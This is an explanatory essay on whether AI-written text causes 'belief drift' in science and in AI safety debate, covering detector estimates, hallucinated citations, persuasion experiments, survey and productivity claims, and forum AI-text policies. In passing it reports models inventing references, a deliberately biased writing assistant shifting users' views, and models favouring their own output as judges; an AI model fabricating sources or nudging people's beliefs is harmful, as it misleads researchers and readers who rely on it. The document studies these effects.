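For belief drift, it matters most whether a model supplied the claims or only improved the wording. Much AI help seems to be only editing. Saad and Ting found 392 astronomy papers whose authors disclosed using a model, and nearly all of those authors said they had used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. But authors may be more willing to disclose editing than other uses, and only 0.81% of the 2025 papers included any disclosure of model use.

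DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, looked for sudden changes of style within arXiv papers, which might appear if a model had written some passages and a person the rest. They concluded that authors mostly used models to edit. Their test can't easily recognise a paper written entirely by a model, because its style would also be uniform, and models have improved since then.

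Where the AI text appears gives more reason for concern. Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word extracts so that long sections would not score higher because of their length. In December 2025, they estimated that models had helped with 68% of discussion extracts, 67% of abstracts and 59% of introduction extracts, but only 32% of methods extracts. Authors therefore use models most where they summarise, interpret and restate what a field knows. Many statements in these sections give background that reviewers are least likely to check. Kobak warned that using models to write or revise introductions could distort a field's mainstream views, according to Wang (2026) in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report on the study.

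### Correcting a detector's figure

A detector flags some human-written papers by mistake and misses some AI-written ones, so the share it flags isn't the share that models wrote. Suppose models wrote a share p of the papers. If the detector misses a share m of those, and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share it flags is:

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

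In July 2026, the pseudonymous developer dopamine_daddy (2026) published *How we measured AI writing across arXiv, and where the measurement breaks*, which applies their detector to the full text of 12,750 papers from 2021 to 2026. The detector flagged about 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT, 39% of those from January 2026, and about 32% of those from 2026 up to July. If it misses a fifth of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others, the corrected figure for 2026 is (0.32 − 0.004) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.004), or about 40%.

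| Share of AI-written papers missed | Corrected share for 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 53% |

The miss rate therefore matters much more here than the false alarms, and it is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent papers a model wrote. Anyone can count false alarms by running a detector on papers from 2021. The 20% is an assumption, though a plausible one. In tests by Richard She, Pangram classified every section rewritten by ChatGPT5 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as fully AI-written, but only 24 of the 30 rewritten by ChatGPT5.1, which the detector's training did not yet fully cover. Human editing also hides AI text, and one reader of the July estimate reported that Pangram rated a model's text as fully human-written after a second program had reworded it.

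False alarms matter more when a detector flags few papers. The July study flagged about 0.7% of mathematics papers. If the 0.4% false alarm rate also applies to mathematics, more than half of those flags were mistakes. Elazar and Antoniak found a higher false alarm rate with a second method, based on word frequencies, which attributed 13.1% of computer science reviews from before ChatGPT to AI. After they removed this bias with the correction above, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, the second method put AI-written text at 28% of reviews and 19% of ordinary papers in 2025, well below Pangram's figures.

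The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same over time. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) describes how a detector trained on old arXiv papers could produce a false trend. It might recognise those papers and label them human-written, but label new ones at random. The flagged share would then jump from 0% to 50% with no change in how people write. The post concludes that the observed trend doesn't match this pattern. Pangram's figures for ordinary computer science papers rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025, which looks more like growing use of AI than a sudden failure of the detector.

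Saad and Ting found that the excess use of AI-linked words fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, as writers learned to avoid them. If other signs of AI writing are fading too, detectors will miss more of it each year, and the measured share of AI-written text could stay flat while the true share rises.

### AI-written reviews and the number of papers

Judging each claim at first reading is the best-supported protection against the effect of repetition, and researchers are most likely to do this during peer review. A reviewer who asks a model to write the review may skip that step. Richard She cites a report that Pangram had found AI-written text in manuscripts and peer reviews at the American Association for Cancer Research, almost always without disclosure. Another study found that the estimated share of AI-written reviews at conferences rose as deadlines approached, which suggests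 that some reviewers use models to save time. Neither finding shows how carefully those reviewers read the papers, since a reviewer may form a judgment first and use a model only to write it up.

Reviewers and moderators also have more to read. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would stop accepting unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science. It cited an increase in AI-written ones but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak confirmed that such papers were more likely to be AI-written, but estimated that computer science had almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds. The rule therefore doesn't affect most AI-written papers. But reviews mainly restate others' findings, so excluding them may reduce repetition more than excluding the same number of other papers would.

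Counts of papers can also be misleading. A reader of *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a blog post on an apparent surge in physics preprints, commented that the surge disappeared when papers were sorted by their original submission date. The post had used the date of the latest revision, and many authors had recently revised older papers.

### Whether AI text repeats claims or only sounds alike

Papers can share a style without making the same claims. Greater similarity in wording would matter less for belief drift than an increase in papers that support the same conclusion without new evidence.

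In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to divide recent health informatics papers into those with and without signs of AI assistance, as part of an analysis of 69,209 articles. The AI-assisted papers each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were closer in meaning to the average for their topics. But they also cited more references, from a wider range of subjects, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the field's papers all relied on the same few sources.

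The narrowing may partly reflect style. Feng and colleagues measured closeness by converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers, which can reflect wording as well as content. If models push abstracts towards a standard way of writing, the abstracts will move closer together even when the findings differ. The groups also differed in other ways, with more first authors from non-English-speaking countries among the AI-assisted papers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, found that AI use was higher in crowded research areas, where papers would resemble one another anyway.

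Research proposals show clearer signs of repetition. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 awards from two US funding agencies between 2021 and 2025. The study linked the use of language models to more generic ideas, which often replicated earlier projects. An earlier version, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026), suggests that models may tend to produce language typical of the discipline because they learn from published papers and records of funded projects. Because proposals determine which claims people test, a field whose proposals become more alike will have fewer chances to discover that a popular assumption is wrong.

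Not all the evidence points towards narrowing. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) analysed about two million papers from 2021 to 2024, measuring how much of each paper resembled AI-written text. Before 2023, papers with more such text were no more likely, or slightly less likely, to disrupt earlier lines of research. This relationship changed sharply in 2023. Few researchers can have used a chatbot before then, so the earlier figures mainly reflect how some people naturally write, and the change is more informative than the relationship in any one year. However, the researchers who adopted AI may have differed from those who already wrote in that style.

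Naddaf (2025), in *AI linked to explosion of low-quality biomedical research papers*, reported on hundreds of studies that seemed to follow a template. Each used a public data set to link a complex health condition to a single variable. Such papers contain new analyses rather than restatements, but they can still fill a field with false claims if researchers test many variables and publish only the links that appear by chance. Language models make those results quicker to write up, which could add to the imbalance between positive and negative results that Nissen and colleagues described.

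AI editing may also make a claim more convincing without repeating it. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026), 20 specialists found scientific texts more understandable and exciting overall after a model had edited them. If statements seem truer when they are easier to read, AI-edited papers could gain some credibility from their style alone. But the specialists did not rate whether any claims were true, and the edited texts tended to use longer and more complex words, which might make them harder for other readers.

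Readers could adjust by giving less weight to good writing. Data & Society's *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* argues that presentation now takes little effort, so readers have to look harder at the substance. They would lose a useful shortcut, since clear writing used to take effort and careless authors often did without it. So far, readers don't seem to be discounting AI-assisted papers in this way. Feng and colleagues found no consistent difference in how often AI-assisted and other papers were cited over the same period after publication.

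None of these studies counted claims. To show that AI-written text repeats claims more than other text, someone would have to extract the main claims from comparable papers written with and without AI help, group those that mean the same thing, and check how many rest on separate evidence. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### How invented references enter papers

References to papers that don't exist are the clearest documented case of false information passing from models into research. A model can make up a plausible title, add the names of real researchers and cite the invented paper in support of a claim. If the author doesn't look up the reference, it can get through review and be published.

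Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a false citation by accident, when Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. Cabanac studies fabricated papers, not dentistry, and didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published. The false reference had therefore started from a real document and changed before it reached the journal. Google Scholar then linked it to a real author, which could make it look genuine to the next reader.

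Fabricated references are still rare but have become much more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the results of an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University.

| Year of publication | Biomedical papers citing a nonexistent paper |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 (first seven weeks) | 1 in 277 |

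The rate of invented references rose tenfold in about three years, with the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with shortened or badly formatted titles, so some of each were probably misclassified. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but it can't show where any particular reference came from.

An invented reference makes it harder for readers to count the evidence for a claim, because it looks like another source but adds no information. The claim may still be true, since an author may know that it is and ask a model to find a source for it. Someone who tries to trace the claim through the reference will find nothing, but most readers don't try, and an author who copies the reference will make it look better established.

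The audit also gives a rough minimum for how often authors publish a model's output without checking it. Looking up a title takes seconds, so authors who left in an invented one probably didn't check the rest of the model's text closely either. Mistakes that come with a real reference are much harder to detect. A model might exaggerate a result, leave out a condition or cite a paper that found the opposite, and a search for missing titles would catch none of these. Nobody knows how common such errors are, and they are the most likely to mislead a careful reader.

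Some institutions now punish researchers who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to FlowingData (2026), arXiv bans authors for a year over such papers and holds every author responsible for a paper's full contents, including anything a model generated. The penalty gives authors a reason to check references, but it will probably do less to reduce false background claims, because moderators can't find them quickly.

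### Whether writing with AI changes the writer's views

Authors who write with AI read its text first, and they may come to agree with it. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that the team had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts in later experiments on other social issues. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not remove the shifts.

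The writers saw new arguments and suggestions as well as repeated claims, so these shifts are not the illusory truth effect. They may also have wanted their survey answers to match what they had just written. But the experiments resemble academic writing more than most research on repetition does, because participants wrote their own text while the model suggested content.

In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues found that participants adopted a chatbot's preferred words after a brief conversation and still used them after an unrelated task. The experiment measured vocabulary, so it doesn't show that participants also adopted the chatbot's opinions. A researcher can start using a word like "pivotal" without changing their beliefs about the field.

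The effect could be weaker or stronger in researchers than in these participants. Researchers have usually thought about their subject for years, while the participants wrote about a general question for a few minutes. But researchers also use models repeatedly, often for passages outside their specialism, such as the opening paragraphs of an introduction. And a model that follows its instructions will usually argue for the author's own hypothesis, which might make authors more confident in what they already think. The experiments with a biased assistant did not test this possibility.

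### Whether repetition affects the models themselves

Researchers increasingly ask models to search and summarise the literature, so what they learn also depends on how models respond to repeated claims. A model that treated a claim as more credible because it appeared in many papers could give a false impression of agreement to people who had never read those papers.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four language models with a version of the standard experiment. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. In separate runs, it rated how true, important, positive or interesting the statements were. If repetition raised all four kinds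 of rating equally, the effect would be a general preference for familiar material and not specific to truth.

| Model | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b (Google) | Higher truth ratings, which the team classes as a genuine illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | Higher ratings of every kind |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Slightly higher truth ratings, but some other ratings fell |
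| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | No effect on truth ratings, and mild scepticism towards repeated statements |

The experiment produced 336,000 ratings, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between models. The team described the results for each model with the equation:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

A statement's average rating is r when new and r′ when repeated, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. The offset is the rise, r′ − r, for a statement with r = 4, and the tilt is how much the rise changes for each one-point increase in r. For truth ratings, the offset was positive and the tilt negative in every model except GPT-5-nano, so repetition raised the ratings of implausible statements most. For example, with an offset of 0.5 and a tilt of −0.1, a statement first rated 2 would rise to 2.7, and one first rated 6 would rise to 6.3. In people, by contrast, the measured effect is smallest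 for absurd claims.

These results don't show how a leading model would treat a repeated claim in a set of research papers. All four models are small and much less capable than the current leading models. Bouleimen and colleagues were also studying whether models can stand in for people in social media simulations, and an instruction to act like a social media user may produce more credulous answers than an instruction to assess evidence. The ratings also depended heavily on which other posts the model had seen.

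The differences between models still show that the effect isn't an unavoidable result of how language models work. Developers could test for it and choose models or instructions that avoid it. The test would need to include both reworded claims that share a source and claims that independent experiments support, since ignoring all repetition would also be a mistake.

The study covered only repetition within a single session. Models also learn from repetition in their training data, which now includes papers that earlier models helped to write. A claim could therefore pass from a model into papers' introductions, then into training data, and then into the next model's summaries. Kobak warned of part of this loop, that a model's biases could spread through the whole literature. Different models already tend to make the same mistakes, so switching models may not break the loop.

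### Whether anyone has measured belief drift

No study appears to have measured belief drift across a whole research field. The evidence covers vocabulary, the similarity of papers, false references and people's opinions in short experiments. A field's papers could become more alike without its members' beliefs changing, and members could also change their minds for good reasons.

Comparing groups with different levels of AI use could detect an effect on the beliefs of people who write with AI, but would largely miss an effect on people who only read AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 28% of biomedical papers from Britain in 2025 had AI help, compared with 85% from South Korea. But British and South Korean biologists read many of the same journals, so a British researcher who never uses a model may see nearly as much AI text as a colleague in Seoul.

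## What this means for discussion of AI safety

People who work on AI safety try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They now write papers and posts with help from the models they study, and many of the questions they argue about have no answer anyone could look up.

### What exposes the field and what protects it

Many claims in AI safety are about systems that don't exist yet. For example, nobody can yet test whether a training method that works on current models will work on far more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the risks of having AI systems take over alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend. It argues that much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Researchers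 would then wrongly believe that a new system was safe.

Specialists also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals. When researchers judged alone, their preference between two proposals matched other researchers' an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. The team measured agreement only between researchers from different pairs, so partners persuading each other can't easily explain the rise. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

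Much of the debate about AI safety takes place in online posts, which most people skim and nobody has to review. The Decoder reports that Pangram estimates AI wrote 29% of posts over 250 words on X, and 10% of those on the newsletter site Substack, from April to June 2026. These figures cover every subject, so the share among posts on AI safety could be quite different.

The field also depends on models from the few companies it studies. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in TASTE, and Anthropic's models were among those that later judged them. If a model described its maker's products or safety methods too favourably, the same slant could enter many people's writing. This is only a suspicion so far, because the studies of shared errors between models did not look at what models write about their own makers.

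However, outsiders can check some company claims very quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it cited a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests general problem-solving. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the test's makers published that score the same day, alongside the 62.7% they got with their own software. They also declined to call the result artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

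Experiments are also replacing some speculation. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the use of prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers can therefore test a claim that some method reduces one of these failures, and correct it if it is wrong, as they do in other fields.

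### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of the over 700 researchers surveyed about AI risk saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A shorter version, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, has become one of the most familiar claims in the debate.

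The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The research group AI Impacts sent it to about 4,270 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them incomplete. Three of the survey's questions bear on the claim.

| What the 2022 survey asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% |
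| Future AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome because people fail to control advanced AI | 10% |

Two of these results could support the claim. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 48% of respondents to the first question gave at least 10%. The median on the third was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more, but only 162 people answered. The second question is the most direct one about extinction, and its result counts against the claim. The median was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave 5% or less.

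Grace (2022), who led the survey, called the gap between the last two medians weird. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But AI Impacts assigned people to versions of the question at random, so different people answered each one. Many people also answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and in a group of 160 a few answers can move the median from one to the other. Naming a specific cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

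The retellings usually omit the low response rate. Suppose 48% of those who answered would give at least a 10% chance, but only 20% of those who ignored the survey would. The figure for everyone AI Impacts contacted would then be about 25%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed that much. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that the team usually offered money, $50 in the final round, so that people who weren't worried would also have a reason to reply.

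For the first question, respondents also had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Someone who doubted that such machines would ever exist could give "extremely bad" 10% and still think the overall risk was much lower. Manifold's prediction market page, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, reproduces the question's wording.

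The survey can also be misread as more reassuring than it is. Its median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle of the group sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. AI Impacts warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect disaster.

Later evidence supports the popular claim better than the original evidence did. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. IFLScience quotes the results as showing that between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave "greater than" a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and that 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes. The first figures must also mean "at least 10%". If 51.4% had given more than 10%, the median for that wording would have been above 10%, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the medians for all three versions at 5% or 10%. IFLScience also mistakenly calls the medians means. Means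 on such questions tend to be much higher because a few people give very large answers.

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues got a different result, a median of 2% on a similar but not identical question. A fair summary of the 2023 survey is that two fifths to half of the machine learning researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, depending on how the question was put. This result reflects the respondents' opinions. They know how to build AI systems, but they cannot test what future ones will do, and hundreds of them may be relying on the same few arguments.

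### Developers whom AI slowed by 19%

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced software developers took 19% longer over their work when they could use AI tools. The finding seemed reassuring because it made many forecasts of rapid AI progress look less urgent. Those forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development, which consists largely of programming.

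In the study, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, so the study is also evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR was careful about how far the result applied. Many of the likely causes were "specific to the setting we study", according to a passage quoted in *METR's study on how AI affects developer productivity*. The developers knew their projects very well, the AI lacked much of that knowledge, and they spent a lot of time correcting its suggestions. In a comment reproduced by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, one of the study's authors warned readers against treating whichever single cause appealed to them as the explanation. Fortune, however, presented the study, which covered only 16 open-source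 developers, as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. In February 2026, it announced that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI (METR, 2026).

| Participants | Number | Estimated effect of AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% slower |
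| New experiment, returning developers | 10 | 18% faster |
| New experiment, new developers | 47 | 4% faster |

The margins of error on the new estimates are wide, and the 4% estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The refusals probably make both estimates too low. Suppose AI would save half of all developers 30% of their time and the other half nothing, for a true average of 15%. If everyone in the first half refuses to work without AI, the experiment will find no effect. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as describing its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

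People then retold the update in two incompatible ways. *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, ignored the new data and said that METR had confirmed the 19% slowdown and that the headline finding "hasn't changed". Other posts claimed that METR had now found an 18% boost, the most striking of the new numbers, but left out METR's judgment that it was unreliable. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected that claim by pointing out that the experiment had broken down.

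Fewer people also seem to have seen the correction than the original result. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the 2025 result as having been "all over the place", but its writer came across the correction only some time after its release. People who cite the 19% figure today are describing 16 programmers who used the tools of early 2025 on familiar code.

The numbers in both claims mostly reached readers intact, but the retellings left out who took part, when, and exactly what they were asked. Readers need those details to decide whether a number still applies. Nothing shows that AI caused these omissions, since people have always shortened what they repeat. Models that summarise summaries could make such omissions more common, but they could equally help a reader who asks for the original sample and date.

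### Why shorter forecasts don't show belief drift

Experts now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Over the same period, the claim that it is close has become much more common, and AI has improved enormously. Forecasts would shorten whether experts were responding to that progress or being swayed by repetition, so the trend alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Even the size of the trend is easy to misread. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, which was 45 years away. In 2022 the date was 2059, or 37 years away. *2022 AI expert survey results* correctly describes this timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date moved only two years earlier.

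In the 2023 survey, the date moved up to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared since the previous survey, so respondents had good reason to revise their views, but they had also read a great deal more about AI. The wording of the question still mattered more than either. In the same survey, the date for the full automation of human jobs, which is close to the same thing, was 2116.

Progress since then has been just as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, according to R&D World. People could solve every game. Within the same year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the lower of its two scores. With OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, it also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. An expert whose forecast had not changed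 at all would need to explain why.

Researchers could learn more from repeated surveys if they followed the same people and asked them in advance how particular news would change their forecasts. Suppose a group's median forecast is 2050, and its members say they would move it to 2044 if AI reached a certain milestone within a year. AI reaches the milestone, and the next survey finds a median of 2038. The group had expected the milestone to move its forecast by six years, so the other six need another explanation. The cause might be other evidence, new arguments or repetition, and researchers could ask respondents which developments had changed their minds.

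Researchers could also ask survey respondents what share of their colleagues hold a view, then compare the guesses with the colleagues' own answers. If people came to think a view was much more common than it was, that would be direct evidence of false agreement. Real progress in AI wouldn't confound this comparison, because it doesn't change how well people know their colleagues' opinions.

### AI-written text on the forums

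Much of the public debate about AI safety takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical researchers. No one seems to have published a count of how much AI-written text readers see on either site. A LessWrong moderator has estimated that the site receives about a dozen obviously AI-written submissions a day, and a user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. If the rate was similar that month, the site received about 340 such submissions, or two for every three posts it accepted. Moderators reject most of them, so the figure is a better measure of their workload than of what people read.

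LessWrong's rules have become stricter about AI wording but more permissive about AI use. The original guideline required writers who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a 2026 announcement, says that this amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. A note on the older *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* also bars first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, so the same rules affect them.

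The Effective Altruism Forum, where people also discuss AI safety, chose a lighter approach. In May, Tremlett and Francis (2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*) asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some disclosed uses that didn't require disclosure, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July, the forum has used Pangram to label posts automatically.

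| | LessWrong | Effective Altruism Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote or heavily revised | Only in marked blocks or collapsible sections | Allowed |
| Who labels it | The author | Software, as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written |
| If the author doesn't mark it | Automatic rejection above a detector score | The software labels it anyway |
| A person's own wording of claims found with AI | No label needed | No label needed |

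The last row matters most for belief drift. Both sites regulate who wrote the sentences, but a false claim spreads just as well in a person's own words. Brad West, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this objection in response to the new policy. Someone who accepts a model's mistaken research can avoid the label by rewriting it by hand. The label will still apply to someone who checked every point but let a model do the phrasing.

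Detectors also miss AI-assisted text that was written carefully. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, complained that LessWrong's rule seemed to cover several widely read AI safety posts that Nanda had written with varying amounts of help from a model. The moderators found that all four posts Nanda listed scored 0.0 on their detector, and accepted them as they were. This was probably right, since Nanda had dictated the drafts and stood by the content.

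Even the marked blocks, which use a different typeface, don't always work. One person involved in testing them at first thought that AI had written only the paragraph carrying the model's name. If people looking for the mark can miss it, people who skim will often miss it too, and the earlier experiment on source memory suggests that many who notice it will soon forget it.

### AI as researcher and judge

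Rules about wording will matter less if AI systems do the research themselves. In experiments by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures in a model while largely preserving its other abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

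Each researcher had at most eight hours to produce a method in a single attempt, without testing and improving it, which favoured the agents. The comparison still shows that AI can do useful safety research when a benchmark can distinguish good results from bad.

Judging research without such a benchmark is harder. Baig and colleagues limited their main test to 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had clear preferences, which raised the estimated agreement among people to 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly a proposal answered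 it.

Newer models have not done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found two models near chance and one below it. Given the margin of error, the difference between scoring slightly below chance and slightly above it is probably not meaningful. The test also measures agreement with today's researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

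Two other studies found similar weaknesses using different measures. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap experiments to follow it up. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models were suitable, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, but the agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. Working as a team didn't measurably improve the proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature up to 2025. The proposals included the topics and methods that researchers took up in 2026, but rarely the concrete approaches.

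Experts compared these proposals with real 2026 papers without knowing which were which. They found that the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. Someone skimming a proposal could therefore think it more promising than it is, because it reads nearly as well as a human one.

AI judges might make this worse. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If journals, funders or forums used such models to choose what people see, text that resembled the models' own could gain an advantage unrelated to its truth. Epoch AI did not test this on safety proposals, and human panels also have biases. But a field that relies on the same model to write and rank proposals has removed an independent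 check.

### What people fear and expect from AI in the debate

The best-known argument for keeping AI text apart is *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by the LessWrong writer TsviBT. TsviBT argues that readers want to engage with the thinking behind a text, and that in 2025 there was no such thinking behind a model's words. One practical consequence, according to LessWrong's announcement, is that an author asked why they are so confident of something may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident of it at all. Even edits that look light can change how sure the author sounds by adding qualifiers or swapping words.

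Readers don't need an author's testimony to accept a proof that a computer has checked. But when someone writes that a safety method will probably fail on more capable models, readers have little to go on except the argument and how seriously the author means "probably". Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has used models for fiction, finds them least likely to help when it is important to convey exactly how sure the author is.

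Nick Laing, another user of the Effective Altruism Forum, worries more about losing varied human voices than about bad research, which other users' votes should push down. Laing would give up some good posts to keep those voices. West expects it would be better to lose some variety and get more good posts, because models let people with demanding jobs share ideas they would otherwise never write up. Tremlett and Francis have tried to satisfy both by leaving the choice to readers, and Tremlett thinks readers may one day prefer posts that an AI has already checked.

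Using AI models to check claims would fit the view that fields correct themselves. A model could look up a survey's response rate or a productivity study's date before a post went out, which would have caught most of the details that the two traced claims lost as they were repeated. But the GPT-4o experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that the author would have to ask the model to check a claim rather than support it.

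People also disagree about how long the present rules can last. One critic told LessWrong's moderators that requiring labels would discourage people from experimenting with automated alignment research, because readers would dismiss good work along with the bad. A moderator replied that current models could not yet do such research, at least not cheaply enough, and that the site would have to rethink much once they could. Within months, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had done such research on failures that benchmarks can measure.
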